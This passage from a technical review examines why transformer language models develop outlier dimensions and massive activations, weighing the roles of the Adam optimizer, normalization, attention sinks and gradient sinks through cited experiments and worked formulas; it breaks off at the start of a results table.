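The second possible cause was rounding. Computers store activations with limited precision, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits. A model might avoid this rounding error by keeping its large values in separate dimensions. To test this, the team rotated the trained model's weights. If the model's precision depended on its axes, the loss should have risen noticeably. It rose by a tiny amount from the baseline of 3.02, much less than it usually varies between random seeds.

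Rounding might still affect the gradients, so they also trained two models with rotations built in. Each layer read from the residual stream through a fixed random rotation and wrote back through a reverse one. All layers shared one rotation in the first model, while every read and write had its own in the second. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

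In the shared-rotation model, however, the outliers had only moved to the rotated coordinates inside the layers, where the activations were about as heavy-tailed as in the ordinary model. These are the coordinates in which the program stores the weights and Adam rescales them. With separate rotations, only slight tails remained, mostly in early layers. One layer therefore has little effect by itself, and large outliers seem to require many layers working in the same axes.

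Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed outlier dimensions to Adam because it was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the axes. They did not train a model with a different optimizer, and they allowed that an unidentified mechanism could also contribute. Their models with rotations reached the same loss without axis-aligned outliers in the residual stream, which suggests that these outliers are a side effect.

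Another experiment seems to contradict this last point, but it rotated the weights themselves. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter transformer less well when a random rotation mixes its parameters, and that rotations covering more of the network do more harm. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the vectors that pass between layers, so each weight still belonged to a particular neuron inside its layer. Adam may well benefit from the standard axes of the weights without needing special axes in the residual stream.

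### Replacing Adam with SGD

The most direct test is to change only the optimizer. In 2024, two researchers trained two identical copies of a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, using Adam for one and SGD with momentum for the other. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The excess kurtosis of the Adam model rose above 100, while that of the SGD model stayed near 0, the value for a bell curve.

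Comparing the models at equal loss matters, since an SGD model could otherwise lack outliers only because it had learned less. The models' size is a more serious weakness. Twelve million parameters is tiny for a language model, and outliers in larger models might have additional causes.

Kaul and colleagues answered part of this objection with a GPT-2 model of 130 million parameters. All four models in the comparison below used RMSNorm with a single scale and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. RMSProp is essentially Adam without the running average of gradients. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others.

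| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

SGD with momentum had the lowest perplexity of the four, so poor training can't explain its low kurtosis. RMSProp still produced outliers, which suggests that the per-weight division it shares with Adam helps cause them. Adam's higher kurtosis suggests that the running average of gradients contributes as well.

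The table doesn't show whether SGD made the activation vectors shorter or only turned them away from the axes. GPT-2 models of this size usually have 768 dimensions. If a value of 432 in one dimension were spread evenly across all 768 without changing the vector's length, each dimension would have a value of about 16. A large component could therefore remain under SGD without appearing as an outlier in either measure.

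SGD is too slow for this test at the scale of current models, so the evidence from larger models comes from other optimizers. Kaul and colleagues kept kurtosis near 3 at 1.4 billion parameters by running Adam in randomly rotated coordinates and changing the softmax. Su and colleagues describe a model of the same size that trained on a trillion tokens without extreme outliers, though Muon alone was not enough to prevent them.

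### Making Adam less adaptive

He and colleagues varied the strength of Adam's rescaling instead of removing it. Their kurtosis measure compares the sizes $s_j$ of whole dimensions. If $X_{\alpha j}$ is the value of dimension $j$ at token $\alpha$, then for $n$ tokens and $d$ dimensions

$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{\alpha}X_{\alpha j}^2},\qquad \mathrm{Kurt}(X)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

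The result lies between 1 and $d$. It mainly reflects outlier dimensions, but a massive activation can raise it too. For example, if a dimension has a value of 1,000 on one of 1,000 tokens, its root-mean-square size is at least about 32.

In models with 130 million parameters, lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced kurtosis with several kinds of normalization, without slowing training. Kurtosis also fell steadily as $\epsilon$, the constant in the denominator of Adam's update, rose from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$. When $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, a weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ moves almost as far as one with a gradient of 0.01, but when $\epsilon$ is $10^{-4}$, it moves about 1% as far. A larger $\epsilon$ thus makes Adam behave more like SGD for weights with small gradients.

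He and colleagues also kept the rescaling but changed the axes. SOAP, a recent optimizer, runs Adam in rotated coordinates. It computes the rotation from past gradients and updates it during training. If per-weight rescaling along the standard axes causes outlier dimensions, SOAP should produce fewer. The table below shows results for a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a language model design from Meta. The first four rows add one change at a time, and the last row replaces AdamW with SOAP and returns $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$. The last column is for a modified transformer block with no normalization at its input.

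| Training settings | Kurtosis, standard block | Kurtosis, modified block |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, original settings | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| Without dropout | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| Larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP | 5.1 | 1.2 |

SOAP cut kurtosis in the standard block from 61.4 to 5.1 and lowered perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Compressing the model's weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity to only 16.43, compared with 59.0 for the AdamW model with the same learning rate. SOAP helped less in a third type of block, with gates on its attention heads, where it reduced kurtosis from 28.8 to 16.7, about as much as a larger $\epsilon$ did.

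The same difference between optimizers appears outside transformers. He and colleagues trained a six-layer network without attention to classify small images, a task on which SGD learns as quickly as Adam. Adam always produced higher kurtosis than SGD, peaking around 40 in individual layers. But in an image transformer trained with AdamW, average kurtosis peaked at only about 20 and then fell sharply. So Adam's effect also depends on the task, and the researchers could not explain why language produces much larger outliers than images.

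### Adam and normalization together

The modified block, which He and colleagues call the Outlier Protected block, shows that Adam doesn't produce extreme outliers in every architecture. It removes the normalization steps before the attention and feed-forward sublayers. To compensate, it multiplies each sublayer's update by a factor below 1, which limits how much any one layer changes the residual stream. It also normalizes the queries and keys, which keeps attention scores from growing so large that each head attends to a single token and training becomes unstable.

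With AdamW, the modified block matched the loss of the standard block at up to 7 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, which covered 6 billion tokens, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block and stayed below 10 with the modified one. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ with the standard block also kept kurtosis below 10 but slowed training considerably.

This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' finding that LayerNorm isn't the cause. They made normalization independent of the axes but kept it in the model, whereas He and colleagues removed it. Normalization can make outliers much larger even if it doesn't determine their direction.

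An identity from He and colleagues' paper helps to separate the two roles. If the activations are scaled so that their mean square is 1, then

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(XX^\top\big)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right side grows as the vectors of different tokens become more alike. The left side must grow by the same amount, through higher kurtosis, stronger correlations between dimensions, or both. Suppose every token has the same vector of length $\sqrt d$. If that vector lies along one axis, kurtosis is $d$ and the correlation term is zero. Rotating it so that all its entries are 1 lowers kurtosis to 1 and raises the correlation term by enough to keep the left side the same.

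In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer where kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar token vectors, with an average correlation above 0.8. A smaller model had even more similar token vectors when trained with SOAP than with AdamW, but under SOAP its dimensions were correlated and kurtosis stayed low. So the architecture seems to influence how much the token vectors have in common, and the optimizer seems to influence whether that common part lies along a few axes. He et al. themselves attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and per-weight rescaling.

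### How Adam's steps could enlarge a few dimensions

Researchers have only partly explained how Adam's steps concentrate activations in a few dimensions. He et al. split each change in kurtosis into a part proportional to the learning rate and parts that grow with its square or higher powers. The part that grows with the square always increases the fourth moment (the numerator of kurtosis). If a dimension of size 10 is equally likely to move to 11 or 9, its average square rises by 1%, from 100 to 101, but its average fourth power rises by 6%, from 10,000 to 10,601. Large steps can therefore raise the fourth moment even if they have no consistent direction.

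In models trained without momentum, this squared part drove the growth of the fourth moment. The squared part shrank with a lower learning rate, a larger $\epsilon$ or SOAP. With momentum, which standard training uses, the proportional part dominated the growth. The calculation therefore explains why large steps are risky but is incomplete for ordinary Adam.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) approaches the problem through the way different optimizers constrain their updates. It reports that activations in models trained with AdamW are concentrated in fewer dimensions than in models trained with Muon, especially the activations that enter a weight matrix. A simple bound suggests one reason. If every weight moves by at most $\eta$, each output of the matrix changes by at most

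$$\eta\sum_j |x_j|,$$

where $x$ is the input. An input with 4,096 entries of size 1 has a length of 64, and the bound is $4{,}096\,\eta$. If the same length lies in a single entry, the bound is only $64\,\eta$. Adam's updates can therefore disturb the layer's outputs much less when its inputs are concentrated in a few dimensions. That could favour such inputs during training, though the bound alone doesn't prove that it does.

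The axes also have a special role beyond the outliers. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched single dimensions between independently trained language models and measured how well their activations correlated over 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models.

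In a separate comparison of Pythia models through training, the advantage of the original axes started close to zero and grew at all five model sizes. An effect of the optimizer would produce this pattern, but de Varda and colleagues did not compare optimizers and name Adam only as a possible source. They suggest that Adam may lead some residual dimensions to take most of their input from a few feed-forward neurons, and so to respond to the same things as those neurons.

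### Why the first token?

Adam can't easily explain why the largest values occur at the first token. Every token passes through the same weights, and Adam's update rule doesn't depend on token position. The rule can favour dimension 1415 over dimension 1416, but the difference between the first token and the fifth has to come from what the model computes.

Kaul and colleagues traced much of that difference to softmax. They added 1 to its denominator, so that a head's attention weights could sum to less than one, and trained a 130-million-parameter model with Adam as before. Kurtosis fell from 515 to 175 at the first token but barely changed at the other tokens (142 to 144). Running Adam in rotated coordinates instead reduced kurtosis a lot at the other tokens and only a little at the first. Adam thus accounts well for dimensions that are large across the whole text, but the extra size at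 the first token depends on attention as well.

Other explanations focus on different parts of the model. Sun and colleagues trace massive activations to early feed-forward blocks that strongly amplify certain tokens, and *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) connects them to gradients that build up at tokens that receive a lot of attention.

Other evidence suggests that the first-token outlier is more than a by-product of training. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters that decode their answers from a separate, protected channel. The outlier formed again inside that channel, at the start token and in a fixed dimension, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it stronger. The paper presents this as a sign that the outlier serves a function. But a side effect of the optimizer could also reappear in a new channel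 under the same optimizer, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for Adam.

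## The view that massive activations serve attention sinks

Adam treats the first token like any other, so the very large values found there need another explanation. The leading one is that these massive activations are useful whenever the model runs, because they turn the first token into an attention sink. The sink lets an attention head leave a token almost unchanged when no earlier token is relevant. There is strong evidence that trained models rely on massive activations, but much weaker evidence that a model needs them to learn well.

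### How a head can do nothing

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to the current token. Suppose a head attends to 1,000 irrelevant tokens with equal scores. Each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to the residual stream. This average is usually not zero, so the head changes the current token's vector without adding useful information.

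If the first token's score rises by 10, its weight becomes $e^{10}/(e^{10}+999)\approx 0.957$, and the other 999 tokens share the remaining 4%. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head then adds only about 4% as much as before. Researchers call this default state a no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing. The head can still respond to a relevant token, because a token that scores 15 above the other 998 would get a weight of 0.993.

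*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker that opens every text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head has a large effect after an apostrophe and very little effect elsewhere.

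Gu and colleagues tested how little a sink has to contribute. They trained small models of about 60 million parameters and gave every head an extra key, an extra value or both, which were learned in training and did not depend on the text. The table gives the share of heads that put an average attention weight above 0.3 on the first token or on the extra key.

| Attention | Sink at first token | Sink at extra key | Validation loss |
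|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Extra key and value | 0.04% | 72.8% | 3.72 |
| Extra key, value fixed at zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Extra value only | 17.5% | – | 3.73 |

The extra key replaced the first token as the sink, even when the key's value vector was zero. When Gu and colleagues fixed that value vector to one with a large norm, attention moved back to the first token. The heads therefore seem to use a sink that adds as little as possible to their output.

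They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to one. Only 0.4% of heads then had sinks, and the loss fell slightly to 3.70. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, sinks returned in 30% of heads. In models with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention reduced the share of sink heads from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10. These results are good evidence that requiring the weights to sum to one is a large part of why sinks form. None of the sigmoid models without rescaling had massive activations.

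To hold 99% of the attention weight against 999 other tokens with equal scores, a sink must outscore each of them by $\ln(99\times 999)\approx 11.5$. Against 100,000 tokens, the gap must be about 16. The sink's key must therefore match nearly every query much better than other keys do, whatever the text. Massive activations offer a way to produce such a key.

### How a huge value becomes a constant

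The model normalizes each token's vector before computing attention. If one of a vector's 4,096 entries is 10,000 and the rest have size 1, RMSNorm reduces the large entry to about 64, as it did the value of 2,622 earlier, and the others to about 0.006.

The small entries hold everything specific to the text. After normalization they have a combined length of about 0.4, compared with 64 for the large entry. Flipping the sign of all 4,095 of them would turn the vector by only about 0.7 degrees, whereas the same change would reverse the vector if the large entry were absent.

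Later layers thus receive nearly the same vector for this token every time. A head computes the token's key by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix $W_K$, so if the large entry is in dimension $c$,

$$k \approx 64\, w_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the row of $W_K$ that belongs to dimension $c$. This row consists of learned weights, which don't change from text to text. The same goes for the value. In effect, every head gains a fixed key and a fixed value, although the architecture provides neither.

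Real models roughly fit this description. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who introduced the term "massive activation", measured the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B over 100 texts. These values averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of only 141 and 83. Without its learned scales, RMSNorm would turn these averages into about 55 and −32.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models by placing it at the start of a text. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations. The first token attends only to itself, so each attention block applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text, which helps to explain why it hardly matters which token comes first. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose input vectors had barely changed from their initial values, probably because they received few gradient updates.

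Texts that repeat a single token also show the link between massive activations and attention sinks. In the LLaMA and Mistral models that Gu and colleagues examined, every position in such a text has the same vector, which contains massive activations. Because no position differs from the others, attention spreads over all of them, and the share of heads with a sink at the first token falls to zero.

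### Removing sinks and massive activations from trained models

The streaming experiments of Xiao and colleagues showed that a model can fail badly when it loses its sink, and the 1,000-token example suggests why. Deleting the first token's key and value from memory forces the other 999 weights to sum to one instead of 0.043, so each becomes about 23 times larger. A head that contributed almost nothing now adds an average of irrelevant tokens at full weight.

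Models differ in how many initial tokens they need. With a memory of 4,096 tokens, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 when it kept no initial tokens, 11.88 when it kept one and 9.59 when it kept four. Falcon-7B depended on them much less, and its perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 without them. Xiao and colleagues also gave Llama-2-70B-Chat a long series of easy science questions in one continuous text. It answered 91.4% correctly when it kept four initial tokens and 0.1% when it kept only recent ones. It scored 91.3% when asked each question separately.

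In the layer where massive activations first appear, Mingjie Sun and colleagues set them either to zero or to their average over 100 texts, then let the model continue as usual. This changed at most four numbers in LLaMA2-7B and two in LLaMA2-13B. Accuracy in the table is the average over five multiple-choice and yes/no tests, on which guessing would score about 40%.

| Massive activations | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
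|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. These two models therefore depend on the large values being present, but not measurably on how those values vary from text to text.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two competing explanations from earlier work for what sinks do. A sink may be a null position that heads attend to when nothing is relevant, or a staging area where the model stores information for later use. The averaging test counts against the second explanation, at least for the massive activations in these two models. Normalization also leaves very little room for other information in the same vector, and the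 first token can't receive any information from later text.

Image models give similar results. Some have extra blank tokens, called registers, which their designers expected to gather information about the whole image. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced every register vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, the largest model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 87.0%.

Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as biases, or constants that the model adds regardless of its input. In LLaMA2-7B, the sink tokens added nearly the same vector to a head's output at every position. This constant may not be necessary, because in Gu and colleagues' small models, an extra key with a value of zero, which adds nothing to the output, worked as well as one with a learned value.

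### Keeping tokens from becoming too similar

A no-op keeps a single attention head from adding noise. Barbero and colleagues argue that many no-ops together also protect the model from over-mixing, in which repeated attention makes the vectors of different tokens more and more alike.

Depth matters because averaging compounds across layers. Suppose each layer moves every token's representation 10% of the way towards the average of all tokens. After the 32 layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B, 3.4% of the original differences between tokens would remain. After the 126 layers of the 405-billion-parameter version, less than two millionths would remain. If sinks reduced the movement to 1% per layer, 28% of the differences would survive all 126 layers. Real models also have feed-forward blocks and a residual stream, which can preserve or restore differences.

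Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers. They prove that

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change, and each $\bar\alpha$ adds up all heads' attention weights between two tokens, plus a term for the residual stream. The sum runs over every route by which the change can travel. A change in the middle of a text can't travel through the first token, which attends only to itself, so putting more weight on the first token lowers the bound. The bound is only an upper limit, and the proof ignores how the change affects the attention weights.

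In one test on Gemma 7B, replacing the word "greatest" with "best" in a prompt caused changes that spread much further through the model when the prompt had no start marker. This fits the theory, but a model that has learned to rely on its marker may behave abnormally in many ways without it.

They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and common in those trained on much longer texts, although the models reached similar losses. The simpler no-op account could explain this too, since a longer text contains more irrelevant tokens.

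The evidence on whether larger models have more attention sinks is mixed. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average attention weight above 0.8 on the start token rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. But Gu and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.3, compared five model families and found that larger models had clearly more sinks only in Pythia.

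*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) concludes that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. Normalization may explain the second effect, because when one huge value dominates the sink's vector, little of the sink token's own content can reach other tokens. The paper also reports that removing the sink token's value vector can bring sinks back even without massive activations. This suggests that the sink mainly has to contribute little, and that a massive activation is one way to achieve this.

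### Compressed middle layers

Activations in the middle layers of language models often look compressed. If a table lists one token's vector in each row, most of the table's total squared size lies along a single direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) attributes this compression to massive activations.

Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value of the table, $\sigma_1$, then satisfies

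$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The total squared size is $M+R$. Suppose the first token has an entry of 10,000 and the other 999 tokens have 4,096 entries of size 1. Then $M$ is about 100 million and $R$ about 4.1 million, so at least 96% of the total lies along one direction, even if $\alpha$ is zero.

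Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, sinks and compression appeared in the layers where the first token's vector became very long. They then removed what the first feed-forward block of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token. Its vector stayed at most about twice as long as the others, the compression did not occur, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. So massive activations produce the sinks in this trained model, although models trained with other designs can form sinks without them.

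They propose that a model works in three stages. Early layers mix information between tokens. Middle layers, from about 20% to 85% of the depth, compress it while sinks limit further mixing. The last layers prepare the prediction. They cite as evidence that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations work best in the middle layers, while next-word prediction improves up to the last layer. But these comparisons use intact models, in which many other things change with depth.

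The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary tokens lose information, because one very long row is enough to make the whole table look compressed, whatever the other rows contain. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the other tokens contributed little to the dominant direction.

### A test with adversarial changes

Large activations may also make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose a neuron switches on when its input is above zero, and a massive activation always contributes 100 to that input. If the rest of the input varies only between −5 and 5, the neuron stays on. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified network without attention or normalization, large enough activations keep the network away from all points where a neuron would switch on or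 off.

They compared zeroing the largest activations with zeroing randomly chosen ones. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four lowered accuracy from 63% to 26%. It also lowered the share of predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial attack (a small change designed to cause errors) from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations left these figures at 64% and 57%. A small image transformer and Pythia-160M showed the same pattern.

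The result confirms that these models depend on their largest activations, but it is weaker evidence about robustness. Zeroing a large constant disrupts the model and lowers its accuracy even without an attack, and any disrupted model may be more vulnerable to one. Setting the activations to their averages would have been a more informative comparison. In GPT and Pythia, the large values also occur at every token, so they resemble outlier dimensions more than massive activations at a sink.

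Fahradyan and colleagues also found unusually large activations in a ResNet-18 image classifier and a simple fully connected network. Neither has attention heads, so their large activations can't serve attention sinks.

### Reliance is not the same as need

Removing something from a trained model shows what that model relies on, but another model might learn equally well without it. BERT likewise relied on its outlier dimensions, but it could work without them after a little further training.

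Xiao and colleagues trained two models of 160 million parameters, one normally and one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. The two did about equally well on standard language tests. In streaming, both had a perplexity of about 18 when their initial tokens were kept in memory. When those tokens were dropped, perplexity rose to 28 for the ordinary model and 1,235 for the model with the sink token.

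Barbero and colleagues saw a similar contrast. A 120-million-parameter model that always had a start marker in first position during training had a loss of 2.69 with the marker and 7.56 without it, a rise in perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. A model trained without a fixed marker had a loss of 2.69 or 2.70 either way. How much a model's loss rises without its sink therefore depends on details of training that barely affect its loss with the marker present.

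Models can also learn without massive activations if their attention heads have another way to do nothing. Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every head. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) reports that BERT heads can hold back part of their update without strong outliers if the softmax can output exact zeros or a learned gate can reduce the head's output. In models with 7 billion parameters, Shangwen Sun and colleagues suppressed either sinks or massive activations without making language modelling worse.

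The functional account is therefore more convincing in a narrower form. Softmax attention heads seem to benefit from a way to contribute little to the output, and standard transformers usually develop massive activations that let them do this. Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks may also be necessary for learning from long texts. The sigmoid models are evidence against this as a general rule, but the small ones were trained on texts of only 2,048 tokens. None of these experiments rules out that massive activations also help training in another way, such as by limiting gradients.

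Existing models may rely too heavily on their sinks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, suspected that an almost constant first-token vector makes attention too rigid. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they masked some of the dimensions that normalization amplifies most before these reached attention. This weakened the sinks without removing them, and the average score on five tests rose from 64.4% to 64.9% with no further training.

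## The view that massive activations protect training from large gradients

Massive activations may also help during training. When many tokens attend to a sink, their gradients add up there, and a token with a very long vector passes less of that gradient back to earlier layers. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Yihong Chen, Zhouchen Lin and Quanming Yao argue that massive activations grow in response to this build-up. Their account concerns large gradients at one token, not gradient noise across batches.

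### Why are the values so large?

Attention sinks explain why the first token's vector should point in a fixed direction, but they don't obviously explain its length. RMSNorm turns the value of 2,622 in the LLaMA2-7B example into 64, but a value of 262 would become 63.9. The attention heads would receive almost the same vector, so a value ten times smaller should work nearly as well.

Length does have an indirect effect when the model runs, because each block adds an update to the residual stream, and the same update turns a longer vector less. An update of length 13, about the length of an ordinary token's vector in this example, can turn a vector of length 262 by almost 3 degrees, but one of length 2,622 by only 0.3 degrees. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of these vectors stays stable once massive activations have formed. But 3 degrees is already a small turn, so stability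 seems a weak reason for a tenfold increase in length.

Experiments that set massive activations to zero can't settle the question, because they change the direction of the vector as well as its length. Chen, Lin and Yao therefore studied training, where length has a much larger effect.

### How a sink collects gradients

Write a head's output at token $t$ as $y_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}v_j$, with attention weights $a_{tj}$ and value vectors $v_j$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y_t$. A small change to $v_s$ changes each later output by $a_{ts}$ times as much, so the gradient at $v_s$ is

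$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t.$$

Attention weights carry a token's value forward to later tokens, and the same weights carry gradients from those tokens back to it. A token that receives a lot of attention therefore collects gradients from much of the text. Chen, Lin and Yao call such a token a gradient sink.

Suppose a text has 2,048 tokens and each gives the first token an attention weight of 0.9. If every $g_t$ has length 1 and points the same way, the first token's value gradient has a length of about 1,840. If the $g_t$ point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the length is about 41. The other tokens share the remaining 10% of the attention, so each receives a total weight of about 0.1 on average.

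Real gradients probably lie between these two cases. If each $g_t$ is a common part $\mu$ plus noise that is uncorrelated between tokens and has a mean squared length of at most $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb E\lVert\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L\rVert^2\le M_s^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2S_s,$$

where $M_s=\sum_t a_{ts}$ and $S_s=\sum_t a_{ts}^2$. The common part grows with the total attention a token receives. The noise grows more slowly.

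The length of $v_s$ doesn't appear in the value gradient. A sink with a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the other tokens, but the vector's small length doesn't reduce the gradients it receives from them. A head can therefore produce a large training signal even when it does nothing useful for the current text.

Gradients also reach the sink through its key, again in proportion to the attention weights. But the gradient of its query is exactly zero, because the sink is the first token and can attend only to itself, so its query has no effect on the output.

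### How a long vector shrinks them

The collected gradient must pass back through RMSNorm before it reaches the residual stream. Let $x$ be the token's vector, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ its root-mean-square size, $y$ the output of RMSNorm and $\gamma_j$ the learned scales, called gains. When $x$ is long, a small change to it barely changes $y$, so only a small gradient passes back:

$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal L\rVert\le\frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_y\mathcal L\rVert.$$

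The earlier example token, with one entry of 10,000 and 4,095 entries of size 1, has a root-mean-square size of about 156. If the largest gain is 1, a gradient of length 100 at the output of RMSNorm has length at most 0.64 at its input. For an ordinary token whose entries all have size 1, a gradient of length 1 at the output has length at most 1 at the input. The sink's gradient can therefore be smaller than the ordinary token's at the input, even though it is 100 times larger at the output.

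The residual stream makes this reduction more important. Each block adds its output to the stream, so the gradient at the block's input is the gradient at its output plus the gradient that comes through the block. Without the reduction, every layer with a sink could add another large gradient at the first token. Because all tokens share the same weights, the first token could then dominate the updates to earlier layers.

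A model could also shrink gradients by lowering the gains, but that would affect every token, whereas a longer vector affects only the token where the gradients accumulate.

### Gradients at the first token

Chen, Lin and Yao measured the gradient at the normalized input to attention and divided its length at the first token by its average length over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100. They saw this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, and in smaller models they trained themselves. Most of the extra gradient at the first token came through the values, and a smaller part came through the keys.

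They then followed the gradient through each attention block. Inside the block, the first token's gradient grew most where its vector was longest. But the gradient in the residual stream usually had about the same length before and after the block, because a smaller share of the gradient inside the block passed back when the vector was longer. Qwen3-8B fit the pattern less well, perhaps because of its later training stages.

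These measurements confirm that long vectors offset the gradient sink. They are weaker evidence that this is why the vectors became long, since the RMSNorm formula implies smaller gradients for long vectors whatever made them long.

Independent measurements support the first part of the account, the link from attention to gradients. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on documents separated by an end-of-text marker, then inserted the marker at different places in test texts. At the start of a text, the marker's value gradient was 41 times the average for other tokens. The ratio fell to 29 a quarter of the way through and 21 three quarters of the way through. The marker was the strongest attention sink in about 90% of cases wherever they put it. So the gradient sink follows the attention sink, and it weakens when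 fewer later tokens contribute gradients.

### The V-scale test

If massive activations grow in response to gradient sinks, they should shrink when something else reduces the gradients. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with V-scale, which rescales each value vector before the head uses it:

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v.$$

Each head learns its own $C$, which starts at the typical squared length of a value vector. At that starting value, V-scale halves a vector of typical length. A vector one tenth the typical length shrinks to about 1% of its own length, and at most 3% of the gradient passes back through it. Sinks usually have short value vectors, so V-scale acts mainly on them. A head can still form a sink because V-scale doesn't change the formula for the attention weights.

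They trained matched pairs of models with about 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, on 10 to 26 billion tokens of web text. In the 300-million-parameter pair, V-scale lowered the first token's gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. Some excess remained because V-scale doesn't block gradients that arrive through the keys.

Attention sinks stayed strong and grew slightly in some layers, while the first token's vector became clearly shorter. The paper charts the fall in massive activations but gives no overall figure for it. The feed-forward blocks, which V-scale does not act on directly, produced much smaller values at the first token. Their output fell by more than that of the attention blocks, so V-scale must have changed what the model learned as well as shrinking the values directly.

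An important weakness of V-scale as a test is that it also shortens the sink's value vector in the forward pass, which makes it easier for a head to do nothing. Massive activations could fall for that reason instead. To separate the two explanations, Chen, Lin and Yao added a control that alters only the backward pass and leaves the values unchanged. This control is a cleaner test of their account, but they ran it only at 300 million parameters. The results at the other two sizes come from V-scale, which alters both passes.

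V-scale had little effect on ordinary language modelling at 1 billion parameters. The table also includes retrieval tests, in which the model must find a stated fact in a text of 2,048 tokens. In the last two columns, the weights and activations are quantized to 8 bits, and each layer uses one fixed scale for all tokens' activations.

| Test | Standard | V-scale | Standard, 8-bit | V-scale, 8-bit |
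|---|---|---|---|---|
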